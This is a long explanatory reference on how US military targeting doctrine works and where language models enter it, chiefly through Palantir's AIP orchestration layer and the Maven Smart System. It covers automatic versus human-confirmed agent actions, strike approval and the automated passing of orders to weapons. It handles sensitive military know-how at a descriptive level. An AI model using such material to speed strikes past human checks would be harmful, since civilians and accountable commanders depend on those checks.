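# Language-model platforms in military planning and targeting: Palantir AIP, Maven Smart System, Donovan and Thunderforge

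## How military planning and targeting work, and where a language model can enter

The US military uses several software platforms that connect commercial language models (AI models that read and write text, such as Claude, GPT, Gemini or Grok) to intelligence data, maps, planning tools and the procedures through which commanders order strikes. Palantir, a data-analytics company, sells the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP) and is the main contractor for the Maven Smart System. Military headquarters use Maven for intelligence and targeting, and it uses language models through AIP. Scale AI, which began by labelling training data for other AI developers, sells Donovan, a tool for analysing documents and assisting planners. Thunderforge applies language models to the planning of whole campaigns. It is a project of the Defense Innovation Unit, the office that links Silicon Valley with the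 US Department of Defense, which the administration also calls the Department of War.

A language model's contribution to a strike depends on where its output enters a long military procedure and how many people must still act before anyone fires. Outsiders can establish this only in part, because much of the record is classified and the rest consists of vendor demonstrations, official statements, court records, test results and anonymous accounts, which vary in reliability. But the military publishes much of the procedure itself as doctrine.

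### The targeting cycle

*Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018) defines targeting as selecting and prioritizing targets and matching a suitable response to each. A target is any entity or object that performs a function for the adversary, such as a radar, a commander or a fuel pipeline. The response may be to bomb the target or jam a signal. Staffs work through a six-phase targeting cycle and may run parts of several phases at once.

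The cycle begins when the joint force commander, who leads units from several services in one operation, sets the operation's objectives and issues targeting guidance. The guidance covers priorities, criteria for identifying targets, the actions forces may take against them, and any delegation of authority to validate targets or approve the target list.

In the second phase, target development, analysts usually start from a system, such as the adversary's air defences, and break it down into airfields, early-warning radars, missile sites, fuel stores and individual runways. They ask how much each part matters and how quickly the adversary could repair or replace it. For each candidate target they open an electronic target folder, which holds the intelligence, operational, planning and legal material. A board or similar body then validates the candidate by checking it against the commander's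 guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the directives that set out when and how forces may fight). If there is a high risk that analysts have misidentified a site, or if the site may serve civilians as well as soldiers, the commander can also ask the intelligence agencies to vet it, but keeps the authority to strike even if they express doubt. The air, land and sea components and other bodies submit target nominations, which are formal proposals to strike, only after validation. Staff then merge the nominations into one prioritised draft list.

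Staffs also keep a separate no-strike list of objects that international law or the rules of engagement protect, including hospitals, schools, religious sites and the embassies of countries outside the conflict. They are supposed to update it continuously. The list helps only the places that someone has entered correctly, so a school recorded as something else gets no benefit from it, even though the law still protects the school.

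The next step is capabilities analysis, in which specialists match weapons to the weak points of each target, calculate how many weapons of a given type would achieve the desired damage, and estimate the harm to civilians and their property. They calculate much of this from the target's size and hardness and the weapon's release altitude and angle of fall. The Joint Chiefs of Staff nevertheless rule out deciding by numbers alone. Staffs must refer a target to the Secretary of Defense or the President if the expected collateral damage exceeds a set threshold.

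In the fourth phase the commander approves, rejects or amends the draft list, and the components assign aircraft, munitions and crews and issue their orders. Units then plan and carry out the missions, which includes confirming that the target is still valid and still at the location recorded in its folder. In the last phase, combat assessment, staff judge whether the strike had the intended effect and whether to recommend another.

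Almost every phase of planning and targeting uses or produces text, such as guidance, intelligence reports, target folders, legal advice, orders and assessments. A language model could therefore be used in almost any of them. A reader who is told only that a headquarters "uses AI for targeting" learns very little about which phase is involved.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The same cycle runs at two very different speeds. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that staffs know about early enough to schedule. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, air planners normally work 72 to 96 hours ahead of the air tasking order, the document that assigns aircraft to missions for one day. They usually have five orders in progress at once, from one already being assessed to one that has only objectives. Combatant commands, the headquarters responsible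 for a region such as the Middle East or a function such as special operations, keep target databases for their contingency plans in peacetime, so a site may have a target folder long before anybody nominates it.

Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear too late for the day's order or change after it is issued, and staff may have to complete it in minutes. Its six steps are find (detect an object), fix (establish its identity and exact position), track (keep sensors on it), target (select an effect and a weapon and obtain approval), engage (order the engagement) and assess (look at the result). The Air Force notes that this sequence is also called the "kill chain". Whether targeting is deliberate or dynamic does not depend on whether the object moves. A building, for example, may become a target only once a particular person arrives there.

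On paper, dynamic targeting requires the same work as deliberate targeting, in less time. In the "target" step, the duty team has to review the no-strike list, validate the target, match a weapon and estimate collateral damage. Deliberate targeting spreads these tasks over days. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that staff may describe a dynamic target in less detail before the strike. If authorized, the air commander can also delegate engagement authority for time-sensitive targets to the chief of the combat operations division, though certain sensitive targets still need approval from above the joint force commander.

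If software feeds a mistaken summary into a three-day cycle, it passes through analysts, a validation board, weapons specialists, a commander and an aircrew, any of whom might catch the mistake. In a ten-minute cycle, one team in one room may do much of that work, which leaves fewer chances to catch it.

It is harder to say whether faster software removes checks or only drudgery. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argue that AI could let the military reconsider its decades-old 72-hour timeline for planning air missions, but they also expect new risks. There is evidence that much of the old process was clerical. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, quotes an interview in which Drew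 Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said people once spent 97 percent of their time obtaining data. His figure is a recollection rather than a measurement, and he has a stake in the project. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets per hour* quotes a list of the manual work in the Army's older procedure: collecting data, processing it, seeking permission, matching munitions and granting permission. Software can plausibly shorten the data work without loss, but shortening the permission steps is different because people spend part of that time thinking about the target.

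### Theater planning

A theater is the region for which a combatant command is responsible. In theater planning, the command decides what to do there and with which forces and supplies. Joint planning ties the training, mobilization, deployment, employment and sustainment of forces to military objectives, according to *JP 5-0, Joint Planning (2017)*, a summary by the military handbook publisher The Lightning Press. A campaign plan directs a command's daily activity outside combat. Contingency plans prepare for possible wars and crises, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning* treats them as branches and sequels of the campaign plan. In a crisis, planners use much the same process but have less time.

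This work typically produces courses of action, which are proposed ways of carrying out a mission that commanders compare with one another. For example, a command that has to reinforce an ally might compare sending troops early by air with little equipment to sending heavier units by sea three weeks later. Neither plan includes a specific target, so before either can lead to a strike, someone has to issue targeting guidance, develop and validate a target, choose a weapon, approve the list and task a unit.

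Planning errors can carry through to strikes. Staffs use plans to decide which enemy systems matter most and in what order to attack them, so a false assumption about how an adversary moves its missiles could shape hundreds of later target nominations. An error in one target folder usually affects only one site. Planners do have more time, at least outside a crisis, for other people to challenge their assumptions.

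### Three kinds of software under one name

News reports about military AI often conflate computer vision, ranking algorithms and language models, although the three take different inputs, produce different outputs and fail in different ways.

Computer vision finds and labels objects in images or video. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* lists some of the objects that one set of algorithms detects in satellite imagery, including missile launchers, towed artillery, radars and surface vessels. After a satellite pass, the detections appear as a live layer in the Maven Smart System for the whole staff. The output is a label and a place on a map. A typical error is a wrong label, such as a civilian lorry marked as a launcher.

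A ranking algorithm is used after someone has selected a target. CSIS describes one in Maven that proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets available for a strike, and the Pentagon's public demonstrations show users comparing such options by time to strike, distance and fuel. A formula using positions, ranges and fuel states could produce this kind of ranking without a language model. If the position data are stale, the list comes out in the wrong order.

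A language model works on text. It can condense forty intelligence reports into a page, answer a question in ordinary English, turn that question into a database query, or draft a course of action. It can also make claims that no record supports, and a reader can't tell these from correct answers by the wording alone.

The three can feed one another, which explains part of the confusion. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (the Pentagon agency for imagery and maps), told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns in them over time. In such an arrangement, the language model receives the labels, including any false ones, rather than the photographs themselves.

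According to *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), Project Maven began in 2017 as a computer vision effort, while the Pentagon's interest in models like ChatGPT took off only after 2022. The report also lists these general-purpose models separately from the systems for surveillance and target selection. A claim that "Maven" found a target is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a language model was involved.

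### What an orchestration platform adds

On its own, a language model generates text from what it learned in training and what the user types. It cannot look up this morning's reports or send an order. An orchestration platform is software that passes data and instructions to one or more models, lets them call tools, and puts their output into a workflow.

In an invented example, a supply officer asks on Monday morning which fuel depots will run dry before Friday morning's convoy. The platform first checks the officer's permissions so that it searches only records the officer may see. It then retrieves the latest stock reports and consumption plans and gives them to the model along with the question. This retrieval lets a model trained a year ago answer a question about current supplies.

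The model next makes a tool call by writing a short structured request, here to a supply calculator, with the depot and dates filled in. Ordinary program code runs the calculation and returns the result. One depot holds 120,000 litres of fuel and its units will burn 40,000 a day, so it will be empty on Wednesday night, one day's fuel short of lasting until the convoy arrives. The model puts this into a sentence and, if the platform supports it, links to the stock report behind it. If that report dates from last Thursday, the answer may be wrong even though the model and the calculator both worked properly.

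So far the model has changed nothing outside the platform. Suppose the officer now asks for a remedy, and the model drafts an order to move 40,000 litres from a neighbouring depot. A well-designed platform sends the draft to the transport unit only after someone with authority over fuel approves it. Its log records the question, the documents retrieved, the tool calls, the draft and the approver's name, so an investigator can later reconstruct who knew what. Engineers use the term "agent" for an arrangement in which a model carries out several such steps towards a task, calling one tool after another.

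The approval step puts a human in the loop, meaning that nothing moves until a person agrees, but the term does not specify how carefully that person checks. The supply officer might open the stock report or might click after two seconds, and the log will show the same approval in both cases unless it also records what the officer opened. Toh and Ayoub warn of this problem in targeting, where commanders and operators are generally supposed to verify AI-generated targets independently but may become too willing to defer to them.

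Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco use the wider term decision-support system for software that informs or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. They say such a system takes in data of all kinds, generates insights for each user, lets users build their own displays, automates steps in carrying out a decision, shares one body of knowledge and connects directly to existing systems. In one of their examples, which is close to the fuel question, a logistics planner receives a report of the units most likely to run short, with options for resupply. In the two processes they studied, ammunition resupply and air tasking, they found that the main obstacle was getting the data rather than writing the software, because much of the necessary data sits in slides and home-made spreadsheets at individual units, where no platform can retrieve it.

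The mechanism would be the same if the depots were radar sites and the draft order were a target nomination, but the data the model can access, the tools it may call and the person whose approval the platform requires would change. The people who configure the platform and the command that uses it decide these things, so the same model can be only remotely connected to strikes in one office and closely connected to them in another.

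### A scale of closeness to a strike

A five-step scale makes the cases comparable. It is this reference's own; neither the Pentagon nor any of the vendors uses it.

| Step | What the language model does | What people still have to do before a strike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarizes documents | Use the summary in developing a target, then complete the rest of the cycle |
| 2 | Answers questions about the battlefield | Decide whether the answer justifies a nomination or another action |
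| 3 | Proposes or ranks targets | Validate the target, choose a weapon, estimate collateral damage, approve |
| 4 | Proposes courses of action or weapons | Compare the options, choose one, approve it and issue orders |
| 5 | Passes an approved order on | Carry the order out, or stop it |

A higher step means fewer human decisions between the model's output and a strike, but not necessarily more danger. A summary that omits the only report of children at a site (step 1) could do more harm than a poor choice between two suitable aircraft (step 4). The omission would also come early in the process, and later readers may treat the summary as the full record. The scale does not cover weapons that select and engage targets without further human action, which are the subject of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

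The time between step 4 and a strike varies especially widely. It may be months for a theater-level course of action, or minutes for a weapon proposed against a vehicle that a drone is following. A placement on the scale therefore means little unless the reader also knows whether it concerns a theater plan, a scheduled strike, or a target that has just appeared.

Step 5 follows the commander's decision, so a wrong digit in a coordinate at this point goes to the crew with the commander's approval. The U.S. Air Force makes units responsible for the accuracy of the targeting data they receive, but it specifically calls for checks on impact coordinates, elevations and fuzing instructions when direct electronic transfer is impossible or fails. When the transfer works, that particular requirement for a second check does not apply.

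## Palantir AIP: the layer that connects language models to military data and actions

A language model's place on this scale depends mostly on the orchestration platform around it, which in the Maven Smart System is Palantir's AIP. Palantir sells much the same product to airlines, hospitals and manufacturers, and publishes detailed manuals for them. Much less is public about AIP on classified military networks, so the commercial manuals are the best guide to how it works, though they can't show how a particular headquarters has set it up.

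### The ontology

Palantir calls its structured map of an organization's data the "Ontology". According to Palantir's *The Ontology system*, it combines data, logic, action and security. Data from databases, sensors and document stores become objects with properties and links, which the company calls "nouns". An airline's objects would include flights, aircraft and crew lists. Actions, such as placing a purchase order, are the "verbs". The logic behind an action may be a simple business rule, a conventional machine-learning model or a function that calls a language model.

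Palantir also says that a military ontology can connect information on the readiness of forward-deployed forces to the processes behind reconnaissance and target selection. In a hypothetical example, a radar site would be an object, with its position, type and date of last sighting as properties. Links would connect it to the air-defence battalion it serves and to the satellite image in which analysts found it. A user could take actions on it, such as "request new imagery" and "nominate as target". A language model asked about the radar would receive this record, so if someone had linked the site to the wrong battalion, the model would probably repeat the error.

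Palantir's manuals describe actions as "edits" to the ontology. Some actions only change records, but the company designed the ontology so that an action can also send updates to operational systems in real time. Changing a field from "proposed" to "approved" might only alter a record at one headquarters, while at another it might send an instruction to a different system.

### Models, functions and agents

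Palantir's *AIP architecture* lists GPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and the open-source Llama among the available models, and customers can also connect their own. Palantir runs the infrastructure between commercial customers and the outside models, and promises that the model providers will not keep the customers' data or train on it. CSIS notes that the choice of models is far narrower on the classified networks where Maven runs than it is for commercial customers.

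The two main things customers can build on a chosen model are functions and agents. A function does one defined job, such as reading a maintenance report and listing the faulty parts. Customers build functions in AIP Logic, which requires no programming. Agents hold a conversation with the user, and customers build them in AIP Chatbot Studio, formerly AIP Agent Studio.

An agent needs only a model and written instructions to run. Palantir's *Getting started* describes two ways to connect it to the organization's data. Retrieval context attaches relevant objects or documents to each message, while tools let the agent query objects, run functions and apply actions. Palantir recommends retrieval context for most purposes because it is simple and fast. With retrieval context, the builder largely determines in advance what data the model receives, whereas with tools, the model selects which ones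 to call, in what order and with what inputs.

Access controls limit what both kinds of agent can see and do, but they don't make the agents' answers more accurate. Palantir requires each agent to take its permissions from either a human user or a defined project, and it applies separate permissions to data and to actions. For example, a user might be allowed to simulate a reallocation of supplies but not to order it. An agent that takes its permissions from a user should reach only what that user may see. If it takes them from a project, the protection depends on how carefully someone set the project's permissions.

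### Who approves an action

According to Palantir's *Tools*, a builder who gives an agent an action can set that action to run automatically or only after the user confirms it. Someone answering the question *How does an Action Type Tool work in Palantir AIP?* on the company's community forum explained that, with confirmation, the agent fills in the details and the user can correct them before running the action. In automatic mode, they said, the agent applies the action itself, based on its instructions and what the user has typed.

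AIP can also start work without a user's prompt. Palantir's Automate application watches for a condition, such as the arrival of a new report, and then runs a function. The function can analyse the data and either propose edits or make them, according to Palantir's *Logic effects*. Palantir's *AIP Logic integration with Automate* advises builders to allow automatic execution only when the action's purpose, possible impact and means of recovery justify it. For consequential or ambiguous actions, it recommends "staging", where nothing changes until a reviewer inspects and accepts the proposal. It warns that without this review, an incorrect proposal could update operational data at scale.

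Builders can switch on a "staged write" mode for a function. The name may suggest human review, but Palantir's *Staged writes in AIP Logic* describes review as a separate option that builders set in the automation. An official who hears that a workflow uses staged writes should still ask whether anyone reviews them.

The approver may also differ. When an agent's action needs confirmation, it usually comes from the person who requested the action, who may be in a hurry for the result. A staged proposal can go to a colleague who had no part in the request. In either case, someone chose to require human approval for that particular action, and someone with the right permissions could change that setting. A command's own orders and the rules of engagement would still restrict which settings it could use for a strike.

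Palantir also promises to log every action by a person or an agent, and to provide a way to trace a chain of automated steps in which each triggers the next. The trace should show whether a change began with an officer's request or with an automation running overnight.

### The tools in Maven

Everything described so far comes from manuals for commercial customers. For classified work, Palantir announced that the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, had extended the company's existing provisional authorizations at Impact Levels 5 and 6 to installations on customers' premises and in the field. Palantir listed AIP among the products covered. Level 6 is the Pentagon's cloud category for information classified up to secret. The authorizations concern the system's security and don't show that anyone tested the quality of a language model's answers.

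The unpublished Palantir documentation on Maven that CSIS reviewed is more useful. It describes three tools that run on language models (Maven Threads, Maven Agent Studio and Maven Logic) and a policy library inside a feature for sharing intelligence with allies. The three tools closely match products in Palantir's *AIP features*, a list for commercial customers. AIP Threads, for example, lets users add documents and ask a model to analyse them, which is almost exactly what Maven Threads does. The Maven tools are probably the same products under other names, although the classified versions may lack some features.

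| Tool in Maven | What it does, according to CSIS | Commercial counterpart | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Threads | Runs tasks and one-off analyses on documents that users upload | AIP Threads | 1, or 2 if the documents are current battlefield reports |
| Maven Agent Studio | Provides interactive assistants with an organization's own information and tools | AIP Chatbot Studio | 2 to 4, depending on the tools; 5 if an assistant may transmit approved orders |
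| Maven Logic | Lets people build, test and release functions without writing code | AIP Logic | None of its own; a function could belong at any step |
| Disclosure-policy library | Forms part of a portal for handling requests to share intelligence with allies | None listed | 1 |

The placements are inferences from short descriptions. CSIS describes what the tools do but not the approval settings any unit uses. An assistant built in Maven Agent Studio that can only look up enemy units belongs at step 2. If its builder adds a tool that matches aircraft to targets, it moves to step 4, although users may see the same chat window.

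Maven Logic is harder to place because people may not notice that a language model produced its output. For example, a staff officer could build a function that reads each new intelligence report and fills in a field called "activity level" for the site it mentions. The function only summarizes, so it belongs at step 1. But an analyst sorting sites by activity level months later might not know that a model had assigned the values.

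The policy library has little direct connection to strikes. Before American officers pass intelligence to an ally, they must check that disclosure rules permit it, a process CSIS calls notoriously slow. The portal can also send releasable products to partner networks automatically, but CSIS describes a language model only in the library. If the library misstated a rule, staff might release something they should have protected, or withhold a warning that an ally needed.

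### The 2023 demonstration

Palantir introduced AIP on April 25, 2023, with a video set on a battlefield, according to Straight Arrow News' *New AI platform can create military battle plans using classified networks*. The scenario was hypothetical, and CSIS describes it as an illustration of capabilities that Palantir planned for the future.

An operator monitoring Eastern Europe receives an alert that military equipment has massed in a field 30 kilometres from friendly forces. The operator types "Show me more details", and AIP displays satellite imagery in which an object-detection model finds a tank. The operator can also ask which enemy units are in the region and, as AI News reported, request new imagery of the location at a resolution of one metre or higher. Closer images from an MQ-9 Reaper drone then show a Soviet-designed T-80 tank.

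The operator next asks for three courses of action against the equipment. AIP offers an F-16 aircraft, long-range artillery and Javelin missiles, according to Slashdot's *Palantir Demos AI To Fight Wars*, which quotes the technology site Motherboard. The operator uses AIP to send these options automatically up the chain of command. The commander chooses from a list that software drafted and can easily overlook an option missing from it. AIP also reports whether nearby troops have enough Javelins and automates the jamming systems.

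Within one conversation, the scenario moves from step 2 of the scale, where the operator asks about enemy units, to step 4, where AIP proposes weapons. The language model only interprets the operator's requests and drafts the options. Computer vision finds the tank, and an ordinary database query could count the Javelins. Under the doctrine for dynamic targeting, a real duty team would also have to validate the target, review the no-strike list and estimate collateral damage before anyone fired.

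The video showed three language models that anyone could download: Dolly-v2-12b, with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model); Flan-T5 XL, with 3 billion; and a version of GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, further trained on an unspecified dataset. Engadget's *Palantir shows off an AI that can go to war* gives GPT-4 as an example of the models that AIP could connect to private networks. Small downloadable models suited a pitch about private networks because a customer could run them without sending anything to an outside company. But all three were much weaker than GPT-4, and they probably could not have written such orderly battle options reliably without a lot of help from Palantir's software or its scriptwriters. The video is therefore poor evidence of what these models could do, and it provides no evidence about Claude's abilities.

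Critics objected mainly to Palantir's assurances about control. The company presented AIP's guardrails, and its secure record of what operators and AI do, as an answer to the legal and ethical risks of military AI. Motherboard, as Slashdot quotes it, called this "the illusion of safety and control". Permissions can keep a model away from secret files, and logs can help investigators afterwards, so the phrase is too strong if it means that the controls do nothing. But the objection does apply to the three options, because a model with the right permissions can still propose a bad plan, which AIP's logs would record but not prevent.

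### Later demonstrations

A Palantir blog post from March 2026 used examples from outside companies. NATO acquired its own version of Maven in 2025, and its Task Force Maven held an industry day that November to connect other firms' software. Companies from France, Germany, Finland and the United Kingdom took part in the integrations, according to *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026), an article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics.

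CSIS describes two examples from the post. In the first, an AI system from outside Palantir detected objects, Maven took in the detections, and users could then query them in ordinary language through AIP agents, which is step 2. In the second, Maven passed detections from drone sensors to an AIP agent, which produced insights and recommended possible next steps. CSIS doesn't specify what kind of steps these were. If the agent recommended another drone flight, it was still helping people understand the battlefield, but recommending a strike would put it at step 3 or 4.

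Palantir could make all the data in the 2023 scenario fit the ontology. Detections from several companies may not fit as well, because one firm's software might label a vehicle "tank" while another's labels it "tracked armour". Unless someone maps both labels to the same kind of object in the ontology, an agent asked to count tanks will miss some.

Wired reviewed Palantir's demonstrations and Pentagon records in March 2026. According to NDTV's report on the review, AIP gives analysts a chat interface to models such as Claude, which could help them review intelligence and generate possible battlefield plans. In one demonstration, the system alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity in radar or satellite imagery, and the analyst then questions the chatbot. This is close to the 2023 scenario, but with far more capable models. These findings describe what the software could do for a military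 user and are drawn largely from Palantir's own material.

Palantir has also described automation at step 5. Rozouvan reported for the defence publisher Janes that in trials a soldier approved targeting information on a phone or tablet and passed it on, after which the system could connect the sensor to the weapon. In another case, which a Palantir representative described in Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (2026), the platform sent a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer over Link 16, the data link that NATO aircraft use. The pilot then only had to confirm by releasing the missile. Neither case is evidence that Claude or GPT passes on strike orders, because ordinary code can put approved coordinates into a standard message without a language model.

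### What "model-agnostic" means

Palantir advertises its software as model-agnostic, meaning it works with language models from different developers. Palantir's *Integrated platforms* calls this the "k-LLM" paradigm. AIP sits between the workflow and the model. The ontology, permissions, actions and approval settings belong to AIP, so they stay in place when a customer selects another model. In that sense the claim is fair. A function that uses Claude can switch to GPT if both are available on the network.

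However, it may not work as well, because builders write prompts by trial and error for a particular model. One model may follow an instruction to answer only from the supplied records, while another may guess at what the records leave out, or refuse a question about artillery because its developer trained it to be cautious about weapons. Someone has to test the old prompts on the new model and rewrite those that fail.

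Tool definitions need the same attention. Palantir's AIP Logic manual distinguishes native tool calling, which uses an ability built into the model, from prompted tool calling, which relies on instructions in the prompt for using each tool. AIP Logic uses the native method only when every model selected for a step supports it, so adding a backup model without that ability moves the whole step to the prompted method. Builders also describe in plain language when a model should use an action, and two models may interpret the same description differently. If the action runs without confirmation, that difference could change operational data before anyone notices.

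AIP can convert text into embeddings, lists of numbers that let software search by meaning. Palantir names an OpenAI model, ada-002, for this in one of its tools. Embeddings from different models are not comparable, so a customer that replaced the embedding model would also have to convert its whole archive again. Changing only the model that writes the answers would not require this.

AIP includes a testing tool, AIP Evals, that lets builders write test cases, compare models and see how much a model's answers vary from one run to the next. Important changes may not show up in overall scores. Suppose a headquarters has 200 test questions, and the old and new models both answer 190 correctly but fail on different ones. Staff who learned to distrust the old model's arithmetic may keep checking for those errors while the new model gets place names wrong. They have to learn the new model's weaknesses,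 which takes longer than running the tests.

On a classified network, the new model also needs accreditation, the formal decision that software may run there. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, said in remarks quoted by CSIS that he could not easily turn on other models because integrating them into classified systems takes a lot of work. Colonel Arnel David, who directs Task Force Maven, told a conference that his team had completed its accreditation work for the whole platform on NATO's secure network in under six months, which AFCEA reports as a record. Adding one model to an accredited platform should take less time, but it is still much slower than choosing one from a catalogue. The Pentagon had to do this work in 2026, when it set out to replace Claude in Maven.

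### What a demonstration can establish

The March 2026 examples are stronger evidence than the 2023 video that the functions exist, because other companies' software had to exchange data with Palantir's, whereas a company can script a video around an unfinished product. Neither shows that military units use the functions. David's figures are somewhat better evidence of use. He said that 15 systems had joined NATO's Maven in less than a year and that it had just under 50 new applications. But he runs the program and was promoting it, and the figures don't show how many of those applications involve a language model.

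A demonstration also cannot show that a function works reliably. The presenter picks the scenario, data and questions, and has no reason to show failures, such as the model proposing artillery that is out of range. To judge reliability, an independent evaluator would have to use cases the vendor had not chosen and measure how often the options were impossible to carry out, how often staff noticed, and how the results compared with those of a planning team without the software. A unit that uses AIP every day could get part of this evidence from its logs, if it also recorded why people rejected the model's proposals.

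## Maven Smart System: from detected object to strike order

The Maven Smart System is the best evidence of how the US military uses AIP. By March 2026 every combatant command was using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and Central Command was using it in the war with Iran. But Maven predates its language models, and most of the steps it supports between detecting an object and striking it don't require them.

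### From Project Maven to the Maven Smart System

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven in April 2017 and put Cukor in charge. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones had recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never seen. The project's software was meant to show analysts where to look. An executive at Maxar, a commercial satellite company, estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's imagery from its satellites, according to CSIS. Cameron Stanley, a former head of Project Maven who is now the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that people who stared at screens for 16 hours a day got tired and missed things, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

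Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir joined soon afterwards but never built the whole system. Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that Palantir began as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a defence contractor that added and dropped other firms as the project's needs changed. Palantir later became a joint lead contractor, as the main supplier of the interface and workflow software. Probasco confirmed that at least 21 companies took part, and some interviewees put the number as high as 70. One company's software may therefore display a vehicle that another company's algorithm has labelled.

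Cukor wanted to connect intelligence more closely with operations, and the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that deploys at short notice, was willing to work with him. Soldiers and engineers developed the Maven Smart System in 90-day cycles tied to a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which started with simple simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps, judged progress by targeting efficiency rather than software milestones. He introduced elements of Maven at Central Command when he moved there, according to Army Times. His focus on efficiency may partly explain why most public claims about the system concern speed.

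"Maven" now refers to both a Pentagon program and a software platform. CSIS uses "Maven" for the whole program, including the computer vision that recognises targets, and "Maven Smart System" for the platform that displays the detected targets alongside other data. In 2022 the Pentagon split responsibility between two offices. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took the imagery work, including the computer-vision models, while the Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the Maven Smart System's licences and managed its text-based functions.

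In 2023, the agency's part became a program of record, an approved acquisition program with its own budget line. It was called just "Maven", according to a Palantir press release quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). The Pentagon did not order the same status for the Maven Smart System until March 2026. A headline about "Maven" becoming a program of record could therefore refer to either.

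### One target's path through the interface

The public sources describe parts of the process, but none describes how a real target was handled from start to finish. Stanley demonstrated the system in March 2026, CSIS drew on Pentagon demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documentation, and Probasco's team watched soldiers and developers at work in June 2023. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that Stanley's video was an "extended Palantir commercial" and did not show everything the system does.

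Suppose a satellite photographs a mobile rocket launcher parked behind a warehouse at the edge of a town. A computer-vision model finds and labels the launcher, and a yellow box appears around it on the user's map. The map can also show other evidence about the site, such as radar data or intercepted signals. Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to reporting by Manson that CSIS cites. People in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. Stanley said decision-makers previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems.

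An analyst then checks the label. CSIS says that people remain responsible for reviewing the labels and that the interface makes this quick. But doctrine requires much more for target validation than confirming that the object is a rocket launcher. An official who says that a human validates every detection may mean only this label check.

The launcher next has to become a proposed target. In his demonstration, Stanley created a detection and moved it into a workflow with a few mouse clicks. Palantir describes a tool for this called Target Workbench, which is laid out like a Kanban board. Cards move through columns that correspond to the stages of targeting, and each organization can adapt the columns to its own procedure. Users need the right permissions to act on a target, so a person decides to nominate the launcher, and ordinary workflow software carries the nomination forward. The launcher's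 card looks much like every other card on the board, whether the evidence behind it is one blurred image or three days of surveillance.

Maven's ranking algorithm then compares the available weapons by time, distance and fuel. Suppose rocket artillery could hit the launcher in four minutes, an armed drone in nine and a pair of F-16s in fifteen. A list sorted by time would put the artillery first, but the drone might be the better choice because it could watch the street before firing and carries a smaller warhead. CSIS says the interface also shows where civilians are, but does not list expected harm to them among the ranking factors. Staff would have to account for that harm through the collateral damage estimate.

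It is less clear what produces the courses of action at this stage. DefenseScoop says that Stanley's demonstration moved on to course-of-action proposals and then to the best asset for the strike, but it doesn't identify the software that generated the proposals. Batir told Manson that language models can help analysts develop courses of action. That would put a language model at step 4 of the scale, but a ranking algorithm could produce everything shown in the demonstrations CSIS describes.

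A person with authority must then approve the strike. In the version Probasco studied, the workflow sent the request up the chain of command. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, reports second-hand that operators click in Target Workbench to approve or disapprove. Palantir says the tool records the decisions so that a unit can evaluate them later.

The former official who criticised the video also described two ways a headquarters could use the platform. It could use the platform to understand the battlefield and come up with targets, which people would then review. Or it could direct strikes from the platform itself, which the official called "a big deal" and said program-of-record status might eventually bring. But the software itself already seems to allow the second use. Stanley boasted that a user could go from identifying a target to acting on it "all from one system", and CSIS says users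 can order a strike from the interface.

Sending the order does not require a language model either. In a 2020 test, Maven transmitted fire orders to a HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. By 2023 it had demonstrated a direct link to the Army's command software, including a program that directs artillery.

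By May 2026 Palantir was describing more automation after a person approves a target. Its examples, which Rozouvan reported for Janes, included the phone and tablet trials and the message to an aircraft's fire-control computer. A company representative presented the aircraft example as part of an automated strike "that works". Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's UK defence business, said a human stays in the loop but each military can choose how far to automate targeting, within the law. Janes understood that some European militaries had gone further than others in connecting sensors to weapons.

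All of this comes from the seller, and it concerns the software underneath Maven rather than any particular American unit. Still, more depends on the approval when software handles the steps that follow it. In a slower process, the people who retype the coordinates, call the battery and load the mission might notice that the warehouse is next to a bus station. Without them, the approver may be the last person to look at the site before a crew fires or a pilot releases the missile.

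After the strike, users watch its effects through drone or satellite feeds in the same interface. Analysts judge the damage, and the system can store their assessments. If they conclude the launcher survived, staff can propose another strike.

### What language models add

Public evidence suggests that computer vision finds the launcher, an algorithm ranks the weapons, people make the decisions, and conventional software moves the data between them. Palantir's documentation for the Maven Smart System lists "generative AI" as one of six baseline capabilities, separately from computer-vision detections and target management. Language models can still influence which targets are chosen, for example by summarizing the reports that persuaded someone to look behind the warehouse. Officials say Maven processes about six million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available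 service-wide*), but the figure does not show how many of those pages go to a language model.

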